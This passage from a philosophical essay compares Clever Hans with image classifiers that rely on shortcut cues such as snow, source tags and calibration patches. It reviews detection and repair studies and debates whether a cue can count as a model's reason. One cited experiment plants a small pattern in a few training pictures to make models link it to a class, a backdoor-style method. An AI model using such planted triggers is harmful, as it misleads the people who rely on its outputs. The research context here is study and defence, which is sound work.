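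The comparison works better for how Hans learned. Von Osten rewarded correct answers regardless of how Hans reached them, just as a training procedure scores only a model's labels. The number of pins and the questioner's head movements were both correlated with the right number of taps, just as the animal's shape and the snow were both correlated with the label "wolf". Hans learned to respond to the cue he could use.

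Pfungst's tests also resemble those that researchers use on models. If nobody present can answer the question, the cue is missing, as it is in a photograph of a wolf on bare ground. If the questioner stays bent until the twentieth tap when the answer is 13, the cue points to the wrong answer, as it does in a photograph of a husky on snow.

But the cues were different. Snow appeared with wolves only because the researchers chose the photographs that way, whereas the head movement matched the right answer because the questioner had worked the answer out. That is why Hans could "solve" problems he had never met. His case is closer to what machine-learning researchers call leakage, in which information about the answer gets into the data a model receives. Pathak and colleagues list leakage among the causes of Clever Hans effects, but the snow is not an example of it.

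A bigger difference is that Hans's response was useful to him. He needed food before he ever saw a wooden pin, and he kept getting food for his answers long after he had learned the trick. He looked for the cue when he lost sight of it, and a horse can be disappointed when it stops on cue and gets no carrot. The wolf classifier processes whatever picture it is given. The labels affected its weights during training, but unless training gives a classifier something like goals, we can't show that a wrong answer now deprives it of anything it wants.

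Saying that the classifier produced the label "wolf" is like saying that Hans stopped tapping, and saying that it recognised a wolf is like saying that he gave the sum. Hans had a reason under the more modest description, because stopping got him a carrot. The classifier gets nothing for producing the label, so describing what it did more modestly does not by itself give it a reason.

The snow could still be a reason, though, because not every reason depends on a want. Someone who sees tracks and concludes that a wolf has passed has a reason for her conclusion even if she doesn't care about wolves. The classifier's label is more like her conclusion than like Hans's stopping. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, distinguishes reasons for belief from reasons for action, and the rationality she defends in animals is practical. So her argument could be right about Hans without showing that the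 classifier has a reason. For that, the classifier would need a state that is about snow and that counts, for the model, as evidence about the animal.

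## What has been found inside models that use shortcuts?

Pfungst could cover Hans's eyes and control what the questioner did, but he could not look inside the horse. With a neural network, researchers can change the input, identify which parts of the input contributed to the output, and read or alter the activations in between. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which differ a good deal in what they do with a cue.

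### The tag on the horse photographs

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that fits a simple classifier to statistics about small regions of a picture. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with labels such as "person", "car" and "horse". Both scored very well on the test photographs, including those of horses.

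Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to see which pixels the scores came from. This method works backwards through a model. It divides the model's score for "horse" among the units of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and so on down to the pixels. The pixels' shares add up to the original score and can be shown as a heatmap. The deep network's largest shares lay on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly in the lower left corner, on a small tag that gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

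A heatmap can raise suspicion of a shortcut by showing how much each part of an input contributed to one output, but it does not show what the output would have been without one of those parts. It also marks locations rather than properties, so a large contribution from a snowy background could come from its whiteness, its texture or the outline of the animal against it. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that heatmaps help little when two features cover the same pixels, such as a background's texture and a colour cast over the whole picture.

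Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore cut the tag out of horse photographs. The Fisher vector classifier's decision became much weaker, while the deep network's stayed almost the same. They also pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, which the Fisher vector classifier had correctly labelled a car, and the classifier's answer changed to "horse". As in Pfungst's trials with deliberate movements, the output followed the cue even when the cue led to the wrong answer.

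Swapping a cue in and out shows that it causes the output, which a heatmap alone can't do. But someone has to suspect the cue first, and Steinmann and colleagues note that this usually takes expert knowledge of the subject. Editing a picture can also itself affect the output. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, discuss pictures whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 as the cue. Blacking out the top half should remove the cue, but a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network might treat a black space as a sign of a 1.

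### Cues that nobody suspected

Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed spectral relevance analysis, a way to look for cues without knowing in advance what they are. It makes heatmaps for a whole set of pictures and groups the similar heatmaps. For the Fisher vector classifier's horses, it found four groups: heatmaps centred on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other equipment, on the source tag in upright pictures, and on the source tag in wide pictures. So the classifier used different cues in different pictures, and even if it had reasons for saying "horse", there may be no single reason that applies to all of them.

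The deep network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In photographs of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all twenty categories by eye and missed this shortcut.

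Grouping heatmaps doesn't always work. Delzer and Bender found that the method struggled on small data sets in which exceptions to the cue were very rare, as they often are in medicine, and when the features were complex. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises a more general worry about explaining outputs after the fact. Cues that appear in only a few training examples would be hard to find by any method that looks for common patterns. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers added a small pattern to a few training pictures of one class. They then added it to test pictures and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose noticeably. One to three training pictures with the pattern, in sets of 50,000 or more, could be enough for a model to link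 the pattern to the class.

Shortcuts can also appear in models trained without labels, which learn to describe pictures in a way that other models can use later. According to heise's *Smart Hans effect*, a team led by TU Berlin tested this kind of model on X-ray images of lungs with and without Covid-19, and some of the sorting depended on notes at the edge of the image instead of signs of the disease. The researchers recommend correcting the unlabelled stage, so that every model built on it benefits. The report gives no error rates, so it is unclear how common the problem was. The finding complicates the view that the cue is a model's reason, because a model trained without labels can pick up the edge notes before there is any diagnosis for them to support. If the notes later count in favour of a diagnosis, that must be because of how a later stage uses them.

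### Birds on the wrong background

The pictures in the Waterbirds data set were made by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto land or water scenes from another, so the background can be separated completely from the bird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird type and background the model handles worst.

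Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of this data, starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of labelled photographs. They then tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds pictures and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
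|---|---|---|
| No link between bird and background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of birds on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| All birds on their usual background | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row was trained without any pictures of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it got most of the worst group wrong. But when the background was removed, the same network, with no retraining or other changes, recognised the birds about as well as one trained on balanced pictures. It had been responding to the birds, but a contrary background outweighed them.

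Kirichenko and colleagues also looked at the scores a network computes for each label just before it gives its answer. The score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that the network processes the two almost independently and adds the results at the end, which is not enough to show that it weighs the evidence.

The networks' reliance on backgrounds depended on the task. When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task and trained networks to tell land scenes from water scenes, the networks used the bird as the cue. The network trained only on the usual pairings of bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 36.1% on the ordinary pictures and 92.7% on scenes with no bird.

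Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measured how the effect grows as exceptions become rarer. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on Waterbirds with different numbers of birds on the "wrong" background. With a balanced training set, it correctly labelled 98% of landbirds on water. This fell to 78% with 5% exceptions and 34% with none. Even the 34% suggests that the network responded somewhat to the bird, since a network that used only the background would have got nearly all of these pictures wrong.

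### Retraining only the last layer

An image classifier usually has many layers that turn a picture into a list of numbers, followed by a final layer that computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each label. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced only the final layer, fitting the new one to a small set of pictures in which the four combinations of bird and background were equally common. About 500 pictures were enough to set the weights for 2,048 numbers.

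On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The best existing method scored 91.4%, and it needed to know the background of every training picture. The gain was larger on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's gender. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. However, giving up the cue lowered average accuracy on the Waterbirds training mixture from 98.1% to 94.2%, because most backgrounds in that mixture match the bird and are therefore evidence about it.

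Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that if replacing only the final layer restores accuracy, the earlier layers must already have encoded the core features, and the old final layer gave them too little weight. This is mostly right for Waterbirds, but their control experiments show that it needs some qualification.

However, much of the information about birds that the network encoded came from its earlier training on ImageNet and remained after it learned the shortcut. When the researchers skipped training on Waterbirds and fitted a final layer directly to the ImageNet features, worst-group accuracy was already 88.7%. When they trained a network on Waterbirds from scratch, a new final layer brought worst-group accuracy only to 53.9%, hardly better than guessing between two labels. The celebrity photographs gave a different result. ImageNet features alone reached 73.1%, while a network trained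 from scratch reached 85.0% with a new final layer, so it had learned to encode hair colour while it was learning to rely on gender.

A second is that any large network passes on a lot of information about a picture, including information that nothing in training taught it to extract. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this with pictures made of two halves. The top half was the easy cue, a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half determined the label. When the two halves matched perfectly in training, the networks answered by the top half and got 0% in the worst group. A new final layer could still recover the bottom half when it showed a 7 or a 9, reaching 99%. But a network trained only on the top digits reached 92.5% on the same test, so training on both halves had taught the network something more about 7s and 9s, but much less than the 99% alone would suggest. When the bottom half showed a car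 or a truck, the network trained on both halves did no better than the one trained on the top digits, which reached 61.4%.

Third, a retrained final layer is a new classifier, and it may read information that the old one never used. Identifying the bird from a network's activations therefore shows only that the information was available. The pictures of birds on grey backgrounds are better evidence that the network used the bird, because the old final layer classified them.

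Retraining only the final layer can't fully make up for what the earlier layers lack. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture rather than shape. When the two conflict, a standard network goes by shape only 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the final layer on pictures without the usual textures, but a network trained entirely on such pictures went by shape 81.4% of the time.

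Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used nearly the same method as Kirichenko and colleagues to make their wolf classifier. However, their photographs always paired wolves with snow, while Kirichenko and colleagues chose pictures in which the cue did not help predict the label. Refitting the wolf classifier on balanced photographs might therefore repair it, though perhaps not completely, because its inputs came from an early layer, where an animal's shape may be harder to recover.

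Later tests have mostly confirmed that last-layer retraining works, but they cast doubt on the explanation for why it does. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a 2023 comparison by Yang and others, in which it had the best average result of many methods on problems where the cue was unknown. But Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied it to medical images and found that a retrained model can do better on its worst group while remaining susceptible to the cue. Delzer and Bender compared repairs under realistic shortages of data. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than the two that did not, one of which was last-layer retraining. The most consistent method adds training pictures generated by making small changes that would flip the model's answer. Delzer and Bender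 also warn that when exceptions to the cue are scarce, no repair can be tuned reliably.

### Changing the network instead of the picture

Le and colleagues wanted to know whether repairs like these remove the cue from a network or only change how the network uses it. Their 2025 study used photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images included a coloured calibration patch, and none of the malignant ones did. A ResNet-18 trained on these images recognised 57% of malignant lesions in test images without a patch, but only 37% in images where the researchers had added one.

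For each neuron just before the final layer, the researchers made a heatmap of the parts of the image it responded to, and measured the fraction of its most active area that lay on the patch. They averaged this over 50 images to give each neuron a score between 0 and 1. Some neurons responded almost only to the patch and others almost only to the lesion. Many had scores in between and shifted between the patch and the lesion depending on the image.

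Switching off the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised recognition of malignant lesions with a patch only from 37% to 40%, though it should have removed much of the patch's influence. Either the patch affects the model mainly through the mixed neurons, or the scores are a poor guide to what a neuron does. The second possibility is hard to exclude because the scores depend on heatmaps.

Two other repairs were much more effective, and a comparison of them shows why accuracy alone is not enough.

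| Treatment of the network | Worst-group accuracy | Average patch score of its neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.40 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced images | 71% | 0.39 |
| Connections removed throughout the network | 73% | 0.18 |

Removing connections and retraining the last layer each about doubled the accuracy, but only removing connections made the remaining neurons respond less to the patch. Retraining the last layer changed how the network combined the same neurons, but the network still encoded the patch about as much as before. The two networks perform almost equally well, so tests of their outputs alone would hardly distinguish them.

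Delzer and Bender describe a more targeted edit. A researcher compares the activations that one layer produces for pictures with the same label, some with the cue and some without. The difference gives a direction, which is a pattern of change across the units that goes with the cue. The researcher then sets every picture's position along this direction to the average for pictures without the cue, and runs the rest of the network normally. If the output changes, the later layers were using something that varies along that direction. This is stronger evidence than recovering the cue from the activations, because it tests whether the network uses the information. But the method assumes that the directions for the cue and the core feature are roughly at right angles. If they are not, the edit also removes part of the core feature, and that may be why the output changes.

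### Three internal patterns

These experiments suggest three ways a network can represent a cue and a core feature. The table shows which of the five paths from a wolf on snow to the label "wolf" remain possible in each case.

| Internal pattern | Best example | Paths it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The network encodes only the cue | Cars and trucks paired perfectly with digits | Bad motivating reason, mental cause that is not a reason, non-rational causation |
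| The network encodes both separately, and the cue outweighs the core feature | Waterbirds | The same three, and an idle good reason if the core feature has no effect |
| The cue and the core feature interact | Skin lesions with coloured patches | All five, including the wayward route |

If a network encodes only the cue, it has no good reason that could go unused or lead to the output in the wrong way, so its output can't be deviant in the strict sense. It is hard to show that a network encodes only the cue, because a feature may be present even if a simple classifier fails to recover it. The experiment with cars and trucks comes close. The network had learned no more about them than a network that had never seen them, at least nothing more that a new final layer could use.

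When a network encodes the core feature and the cue separately, the core feature does not affect the label through the cue, which rules out the wayward route. On Waterbirds, the core feature still affects the label. Suppose the network correctly labels a waterbird on water. The bird and the water both push the score in the same direction, and the results on grey backgrounds show that the bird alone would usually have been enough. If the states that carry these features are reasons, the network resembles a man who visits his aunt both because she is lonely and because she is rich, when either reason would have been enough. So a network can take a shortcut, in the sense that its answers fail when the background changes, and still give many of its correct answers partly because of the bird.

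The two influences can also oppose each other in a single picture. Delzer and Bender show heatmaps from a classifier of smiling and unsmiling faces, trained on pictures with a watermark that was usually bolder on the smiling ones. In one unsmiling picture, the mouth counted in favour of "not smiling" and a bold watermark counted against it. The 7s and 9s are a better candidate for an idle reason, since the network had learned to tell them apart but still followed the top half whenever the two halves conflicted. But 0% accuracy in the worst group shows only that the cue always outweighed the bottom half. The bottom half might still have changed the network's output score a little, and it would be idle only if changing it made no difference at all.

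The third pattern is the only one in which a good reason could work through the cue. Le and colleagues found some evidence of interaction in ResNet-18. They searched the trained network for a smaller one that left out the connections that handle the coloured patch, using the training images without the patched benign ones. The patch made little difference to the smaller network's results, but recognition of malignant lesions without a patch also fell, from 57% to about 49%. They conclude that the removed connections carried information about malignancy as well as about the patch.

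A simpler explanation is that the connections responded only to the patches. No malignant training image had a patch, so the absence of a patch was weak evidence of malignancy. Removing the connections would then hurt performance because the network could no longer use either the presence or the absence of a patch as evidence. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

Vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, offer a clearer case. They divide a picture into squares and use components called attention heads to let each square influence how the network encodes the others. In the example Le and colleagues present, four of the twelve heads in one layer gave the coloured patch a strong influence on the encoding of a square that showed the lesion. Here the cue affects the core feature, but the wayward route requires the opposite. The shape state would have to set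 off the snow state, as the climber's wish to be rid of the weight set off his nerves.

Timing can also be evidence against a wayward route. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens studied film-review classifiers with an actor's name as the cue, and found attention heads that push towards a label before the model has processed the whole review. The rest of the review can't have caused that early push. To show that a wayward route exists, researchers would have to change the core feature in an early layer, then show that this changes the state carrying the cue and that the label changes only because of the change in that state. None of these experiments does all of this.

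## Does the intentional stance make the cue a reason?

Tracing causes inside a network can show that its labels depend on snow, but not whether the snow is one of its reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed settling such questions from behaviour alone. In his view, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict it well by treating it as though it had them. We can easily predict the wolf classifier's labels by supposing that it takes snow to be a sign of wolves. If that is enough for it to have this belief, the snow is its reason for the label, although a bad one.

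### Three ways to predict a machine

Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) describes three of the strategies of prediction that Dennett called "stances" and applies them to machine learning. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. This works in principle for everything, but it is seldom practical for machines or animals. From the design stance, we ignore the physical details and rely on what the parts are for. Dennett remarks that nobody would use fundamental physics to predict what a chainsaw will do if they had a diagram of its moving parts. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do what makes sense given them.

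Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. An opponent can predict its next move much more easily by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position than by studying the currents in its circuits or millions of lines of code. There may be twenty or thirty legal moves, but a rational player would choose one of the best four or so. Dennett calls anything an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", and he applied the stance to birds, clams and even thermostats.

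On this view, a belief need not be a particular part of the machine. Dennett compares it to a pattern we can dimly make out in a noisy picture. The philosopher Jerry Fodor disagreed, and held that beliefs are real states that underlie behaviour.

For the wolf classifier, the physical stance would mean tracing electrical currents through a computer chip. The design stance would mean describing the outputs of Inception's early layer and the weights the regression gave them. From the intentional stance, we would say that the classifier takes snow to indicate a wolf and wants to give the right label.

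### Zerilli's argument

Zerilli starts from the problem that people affected by an automated decision want to know whether it was justified, but nobody can follow a large network's calculations. We can write down every step, but a list of millions of multiplications doesn't tell us how the system reached its conclusion. Methods like LIME produce shorter explanations that are easier to understand, but they simplify the calculation or even misdescribe it. Although critics see this as a defect, Zerilli thinks a simplified explanation is often all we need to judge a decision.

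He argues first from how we treat people. If a machine does a job a person used to do, such as assessing prisoners for parole, we should hold it to the same standards unless there is a special reason not to. We accept parole officers' explanations in terms of what they believed and wanted, even though the human brain is also too complicated to follow step by step.

He then argues that such explanations are good in their own right because they are short and let us predict. Suppose a city council bans tall buildings. Publishing brain scans of its members would be less useful than reporting that the council wanted to protect recreation areas and thought the ban necessary to do so. Prediction tests the explanation, because considerations that really decided the vote should produce the same vote if events were replayed. Prediction isn't enough by itself, since someone could simulate an agent perfectly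 without understanding why it acts as it does. But an explanation that is both short and predictive can be "highly idealized", in Zerilli's words, and need not match the states inside the system.

His main example is a network that takes 80 facts about a prisoner and predicts whether he will reoffend. The facts serve as the network's beliefs about the case, and the generalisations stored in its weights serve as its standing beliefs, for instance that a serious offence by someone over a certain age means high risk. If we knew these generalisations, we could predict the network's scores without doing its calculations. This is plausible, because Dressel and Farid (2018) could predict the scores of one American risk tool from age and number of previous convictions, although the tool used 137 variables.

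Desires are harder to find than beliefs. A thermostat restores the temperature when something disturbs it, whereas a network of this sort only reproduces the responses it learned. Zerilli concedes that its desires are "somewhat trivial", but he thinks they still matter, because a belief doesn't predict an act without a goal. A corrupt parole officer may think a prisoner dangerous and recommend his release anyway. Machine-learning systems have no ulterior motives, so Zerilli thinks we can always assume that their goal is to act on their beliefs. On his view, something in the interpretation of the machine plays the part that beliefs and desires play in the interpretation of a person. He doesn't claim that the machine literally has beliefs and desires, but he doesn't think that describing it this way is just a metaphor either.

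Zerilli calls the wolf classifier "a very pure case of intentional explanation". On his account, it believed that snow indicates a wolf, this picture had snow in it, and so it concluded that the picture showed a wolf. Since snow is not a property of wolves, anyone who knows about wolves can dismiss the reason as spurious. Zerilli thinks the explanation still succeeds, because it gives us what we need to judge the decision, even though we judge it unfavourably. If he is right, the snow is a bad motivating reason, and the label is not deviant.

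Zerilli describes the classifier as a deep learning model that overfitted its training data, which isn't quite accurate. The label came from a weighted sum, and the snow rule would have worked just as well on new photographs chosen in the same way. This matters because he allows that some systems may be too simple to produce anything resembling a decision.

### A hundred pictures

An invented example shows how far successful prediction can settle whether the cue is a reason. Suppose a classifier detects only snow, and outputs "wolf" when a picture contains snow and "husky" when it doesn't. It first classifies 100 pictures: 45 wolves on snow, 5 wolves on grass, 5 huskies on snow and 45 huskies on grass. It then classifies a balanced set, with 25 pictures of each kind. The table shows how many outputs each description of the classifier predicts correctly.

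| Description of the classifier | Usual set of 100 | Balanced set of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| It labels what it sees as a wolf "wolf" | 90 | 50 |
| It takes snow to indicate a wolf | 100 | 100 |
| It wants to report snow | 100 | 100 |
| It outputs "wolf" when there is snow | 100 | 100 |

Anyone who thinks the classifier recognises wolves will mispredict its labels only for the five wolves on grass and the five huskies on snow. On the balanced set, the same person will be wrong half the time. So the intentional stance doesn't let us credit a machine with whatever beliefs we hoped it would have. But the result depends heavily on which pictures we try. If every wolf had stood on snow and every husky on grass, as in the twenty photographs that trained the real wolf classifier, all four descriptions would have predicted every label.

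Zerilli considers a similar case, a model that predicts reoffending from criminal history and age but never receives the prisoner's race. If race is correlated with these facts, an explanation that cites race might predict the scores well. He thinks this explanation would be somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it would draw attention to a real correlation. By the same reasoning, "it sees wolves" would be a valuable explanation on the usual pictures. But people miss shortcuts by accepting that explanation. We want to know how the model will behave on pictures unlike the usual ones.

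The balanced set rules out "it sees wolves", but no test set can tell us whether the classifier takes snow to indicate a wolf or wants to report snow, since either way it outputs "wolf" exactly when there is snow. The two descriptions differ on whether it makes mistakes. If it wants to label wolves and takes snow as a sign of them, it makes 10 mistakes on the usual set and 50 on the balanced one, and snow is a bad reason. If "wolf" is its signal for snow, it has never made a mistake, and snow is as good a reason as it could have. We met the same ambiguity with Hans, who either gave the wrong sum or stopped correctly when the questioner moved. In his case, we could look at what else he did, such as straining to see past the blinkers, but the snow detector does nothing else that we could look at.

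Assuming that the classifier is rational seems to favour the view that it reports snow, because on that view all its outputs are correct. We could instead look at what it is for, as Zerilli does when he says that a risk tool's purpose shapes what we expect of it. But that purpose belongs to the people who made or use the tool, and in the real wolf case it supports both views, because Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin labelled their photographs by animal but wanted a classifier that would respond to snow.

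A follower of Dennett can accept that the two descriptions are tied and deny that there is any further fact about what the classifier believes. The tie doesn't matter for Zerilli's purposes, since either description gives us reason not to trust the classifier about huskies on snow. But it does matter if we want to know whether the classifier reasons badly, because only one of the descriptions implies that it does.

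The last row of the table is a more serious problem. "It outputs 'wolf' when there is snow" mentions no beliefs or desires, is just as short as the other descriptions, and predicts every output. Assuming that a chess computer wants to win replaces a huge number of separate predictions, and no short rule about its moves would do as well. Since a short rule does predict the snow detector's outputs, talk of beliefs adds nothing. Zerilli accepts that explanations without beliefs and desires can be just as good for judging a decision if they are short and accurate. That is consistent with his aim, but it means that the snow explanation's success is no evidence that the classifier has a belief about snow.

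Larger networks may be better candidates for the intentional stance. The Waterbirds networks responded to both the bird and the background. Zerilli suggests in a note that a network wants to assign a category, in a fuller sense than usual, if it still assigns that category when another input favours a different one. A Waterbirds network that labels a landbird on water "waterbird" seems to do this, but so does a pair of scales that tips toward the heavier of two weights. A thermostat does more than the scales, because it acts to restore the temperature. The Waterbirds networks' scores were also close to a simple sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, so a rule that adds the two would again predict most of what talk of beliefs predicts.

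### What a reason explanation has to show

Graff's *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) replies to Zerilli, and to Baum and others who have defended a similar view. Graff argues that methods like LIME don't provide reason explanations on either of the main philosophical accounts of how reasons explain what people do.

On causal or dispositional accounts, a person acts for a reason because of a state that causes the act or disposes her towards it. A motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, in which the person treats the consideration as counting in favour of what she does. Graff finds it unclear how the causal states of a black-box model could supply such an attitude. Snow raises the wolf classifier's score for "wolf", just as rust raises the chance that a bridge will collapse, but we don't conclude that the bridge treats rust as counting in favour of collapsing.

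On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation has to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Galahad's belief about the pins does this by letting us see what he found attractive about sticking them in a flag. Graff argues that whoever gives such an explanation must be able to answer normative why-questions accurately and to assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Asked why snow counts in favour of "wolf", a person guessing from backgrounds could reply that every snowy picture so far had shown a wolf. LIME can only show that hiding the snowy patches changes the score. The researchers could mention the twenty training photographs, but this would explain how the classifier got its weights without showing that it regards the photographs as evidence.

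Zerilli could reply that Graff asks for a literal attitude, while he himself claims only that something plays its role. A weight learned from twenty photographs does roughly what a belief that snow goes with wolves would do, and people can act for a reason without thinking about reasons. As Glock argues about animals, responding to a fact can be enough. But Hans wanted food, which made the questioner's head relevant to him. The classifier's only "concern" is to produce the outputs it produces, which doesn't show what would be good about giving the label. Graff has the better argument here, at least for simple classifiers.

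Graff also worries that talk of reasons gives users false expectations and may lead them to rely on a system too much. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* identifies one such expectation in its reply to the claim that people are as opaque as machines. People who give a reason for a decision tend to regulate themselves to live up to it. If a vet tells us that she identifies wolves by their build, we can hold her to that the next time she sees a husky on snow. A LIME explanation does not make the classifier regulate itself in this way. This difference is real, but it concerns what happens after someone gives a reason. Hans may have had a reason for stopping even though he never told anyone what it was.

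People also have limited knowledge of their own reasons. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that irrelevant features can sway human classifiers without their noticing, and argues that explanation methods can in principle provide reasons that publicly justify an opaque system's outputs. This partly supports Zerilli's comparison with people. But a public justification can give us a reason to accept the label without showing that the model had that reason, just as a lawyer's good argument for a verdict doesn't show what persuaded the jury.

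### Reasons for systems that work

In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue on different grounds that it can be fitting to explain the outputs of AI systems by the systems' practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that we use these systems because they work so well for us. The argument has some force. If a system keeps finding good solutions to new problems, it would be odd if nothing about it corresponded to seeing what counts in favor of them, just as it would be odd if a chess computer kept winning by coincidence.

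Shortcuts are a problem for this kind of argument, though, because their success has a different source. The invented snow detector is right about 90 of the 100 usual pictures, but it would be wrong to explain this by saying that it reasons well about wolves. It succeeds because whoever assembled the pictures put most of the wolves on snow. Schmidt and colleagues claim only that such explanations can be fitting, not that they always are, so they could say that success supports an explanation by reasons only when it carries over to new conditions. That would exclude the snow detector, whose accuracy drops to 50 out of 100 on the balanced set. They could also say that a system that works well overall can have bad reasons, as a strong chess computer can make a bad move for a reason. A capable network could then have the cue as a bad reason, but the support for saying so would come from everything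 else the network does well.

The claim also concerns practical reasons, and acting for such reasons may require abilities that current AI systems lack. According to *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025), these systems plausibly don't have the "two-powers" that humans have. A person can usually either do a thing or refrain from it, whereas a fragile glass breaks whenever something strikes it. If acting for a reason requires a two-power, a classifier that always gives the same label to the same picture never acts for a reason. But someone who sees fresh wolf tracks may be unable to refrain from believing that a wolf has passed, and the tracks are still her reason for believing it. Since a label is more like a belief than an act, the lack of two-powers does not count heavily against the view that the classifier labels pictures for reasons.

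### Motives that the methods cannot supply

Babic and Cohen (2024) challenge the growing consensus that AI must be explainable in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*. They argue that current methods often fail to meet the standards that a moral or legal requirement of explainability would presuppose, and possibly can't meet them. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) put the argument in terms of reasons in *Justifiability and AI*. They hold that an effective explanation has to give motivating reasons, which LIME and similar methods are supposed to give but can't.

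In their example, a black-box model rejects Steve's loan application. LIME fits a simple linear model that gives the same answer in Steve's case, and the resulting explanation might be that he would have got the loan with a higher income. The linear model for another applicant, Stacey, would have different weights, because a straight line can follow a curve near one point but not everywhere. Steve wanted to know what led the system to reject him, but Babic and colleagues conclude that the explanation is only a rationalisation of one decision.

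The argument could mean that LIME is a poor guide to a model's motivating reasons, or that the model has none. Only the second claim would show that the cue is not a motivating reason. Babic and colleagues write that machines do not in general have "readily discernible motivations" and are only useful or not useful, which is compatible with machines having motivations that are hard to discern. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, similarly says that explanations that give information about reasons are difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. But in the wolf case, LIME correctly identified the snow as a cause. To deny that the snow was a motivating reason, we would have to argue, as Graff does, that this cause was not a reason.

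Babic and colleagues also say that beliefs, desires and rationality cannot emerge from a mechanistic explanation, though their case doesn't depend on this. Zerilli has a good answer. On Dennett's view, we attribute a belief to a system because doing so helps us predict it, and LIME's patches suggest which belief to attribute, so the belief doesn't have to emerge from the patches.

Babic and colleagues want justifications instead of explanations, and justifications rest on normative reasons alone. They compare this to an appeal, in which a judge examines the trial judge's reasons and doesn't ask whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, secretly favoured the police. Shortcuts show the limits of this comparison. If the wolf classifier labels a wolf on snow "wolf", the label could hardly be better supported, because the animal is a wolf. Someone who reviewed only that label would approve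 a model that will fail when the wolf is on grass. Babic and colleagues could still catch the problem, because they also require a model to be reliable and let a justification concern the process as well as the outcome.

To assess the process, however, we have to know what the model relies on. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple algorithm for allocating donated organs that weighs all the right factors, but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They argue that understanding such an algorithm would destroy our trust in it. To lose that trust, we need to know only that the car lowers the patient's chances, not whether the algorithm has any attitude towards red cars. A causal explanation is likewise enough to warn us about a shortcut, so the practical value of finding the cue is no evidence that the cue is a motivating reason.

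### Deviance seen from outside

If Zerilli is right that the cue can be a reason because we can predict the outputs by attributing beliefs to the model, it becomes difficult to say when an output is deviant. Deviance depends on the route from a reason to an output, and under the intentional stance the route doesn't matter as long as the predictions succeed.

Davidson's climber shows the problem. From the intentional stance, we use his wish and his belief to predict that he might let go, and he does, but out of fear and not for that reason. With a person, we can usually find more evidence. The climber may cry out and grab at the rope, and the same fear would have loosened his grip if something else had caused it. So a defender of the stance can say that deviance does show up in behaviour if we look at enough of it. This is plausible for accidents, such as the blink that made Yashin's interface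 choose the right command, but less plausible if the deviant process occurs regularly.

We can see this by extending the invented example to two networks, each with one state that responds to the animal's shape and another that responds to snow. In the parallel network, either state can produce "wolf" by itself. In the relay network, only the snow state acts directly on the label, and the shape state produces "wolf" by activating the snow state. Both networks output "wolf" for every wolf and every husky on snow, and "husky" only for huskies on grass, so they output "wolf" for the same 55 pictures in the usual set. Any set of beliefs and desires that predicts one network's labels will predict the other's equally well.

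Yet only the relay network has a wayward route on the strict definition. We would have to interfere with the networks to find the difference. If we suppressed the snow state, the parallel network would still label all 50 wolves "wolf", while the relay network would label everything "husky". The two repaired skin-lesion networks from Le and colleagues' study are a similar real case, since they were almost equally accurate but differed in how much they responded to the coloured patch.

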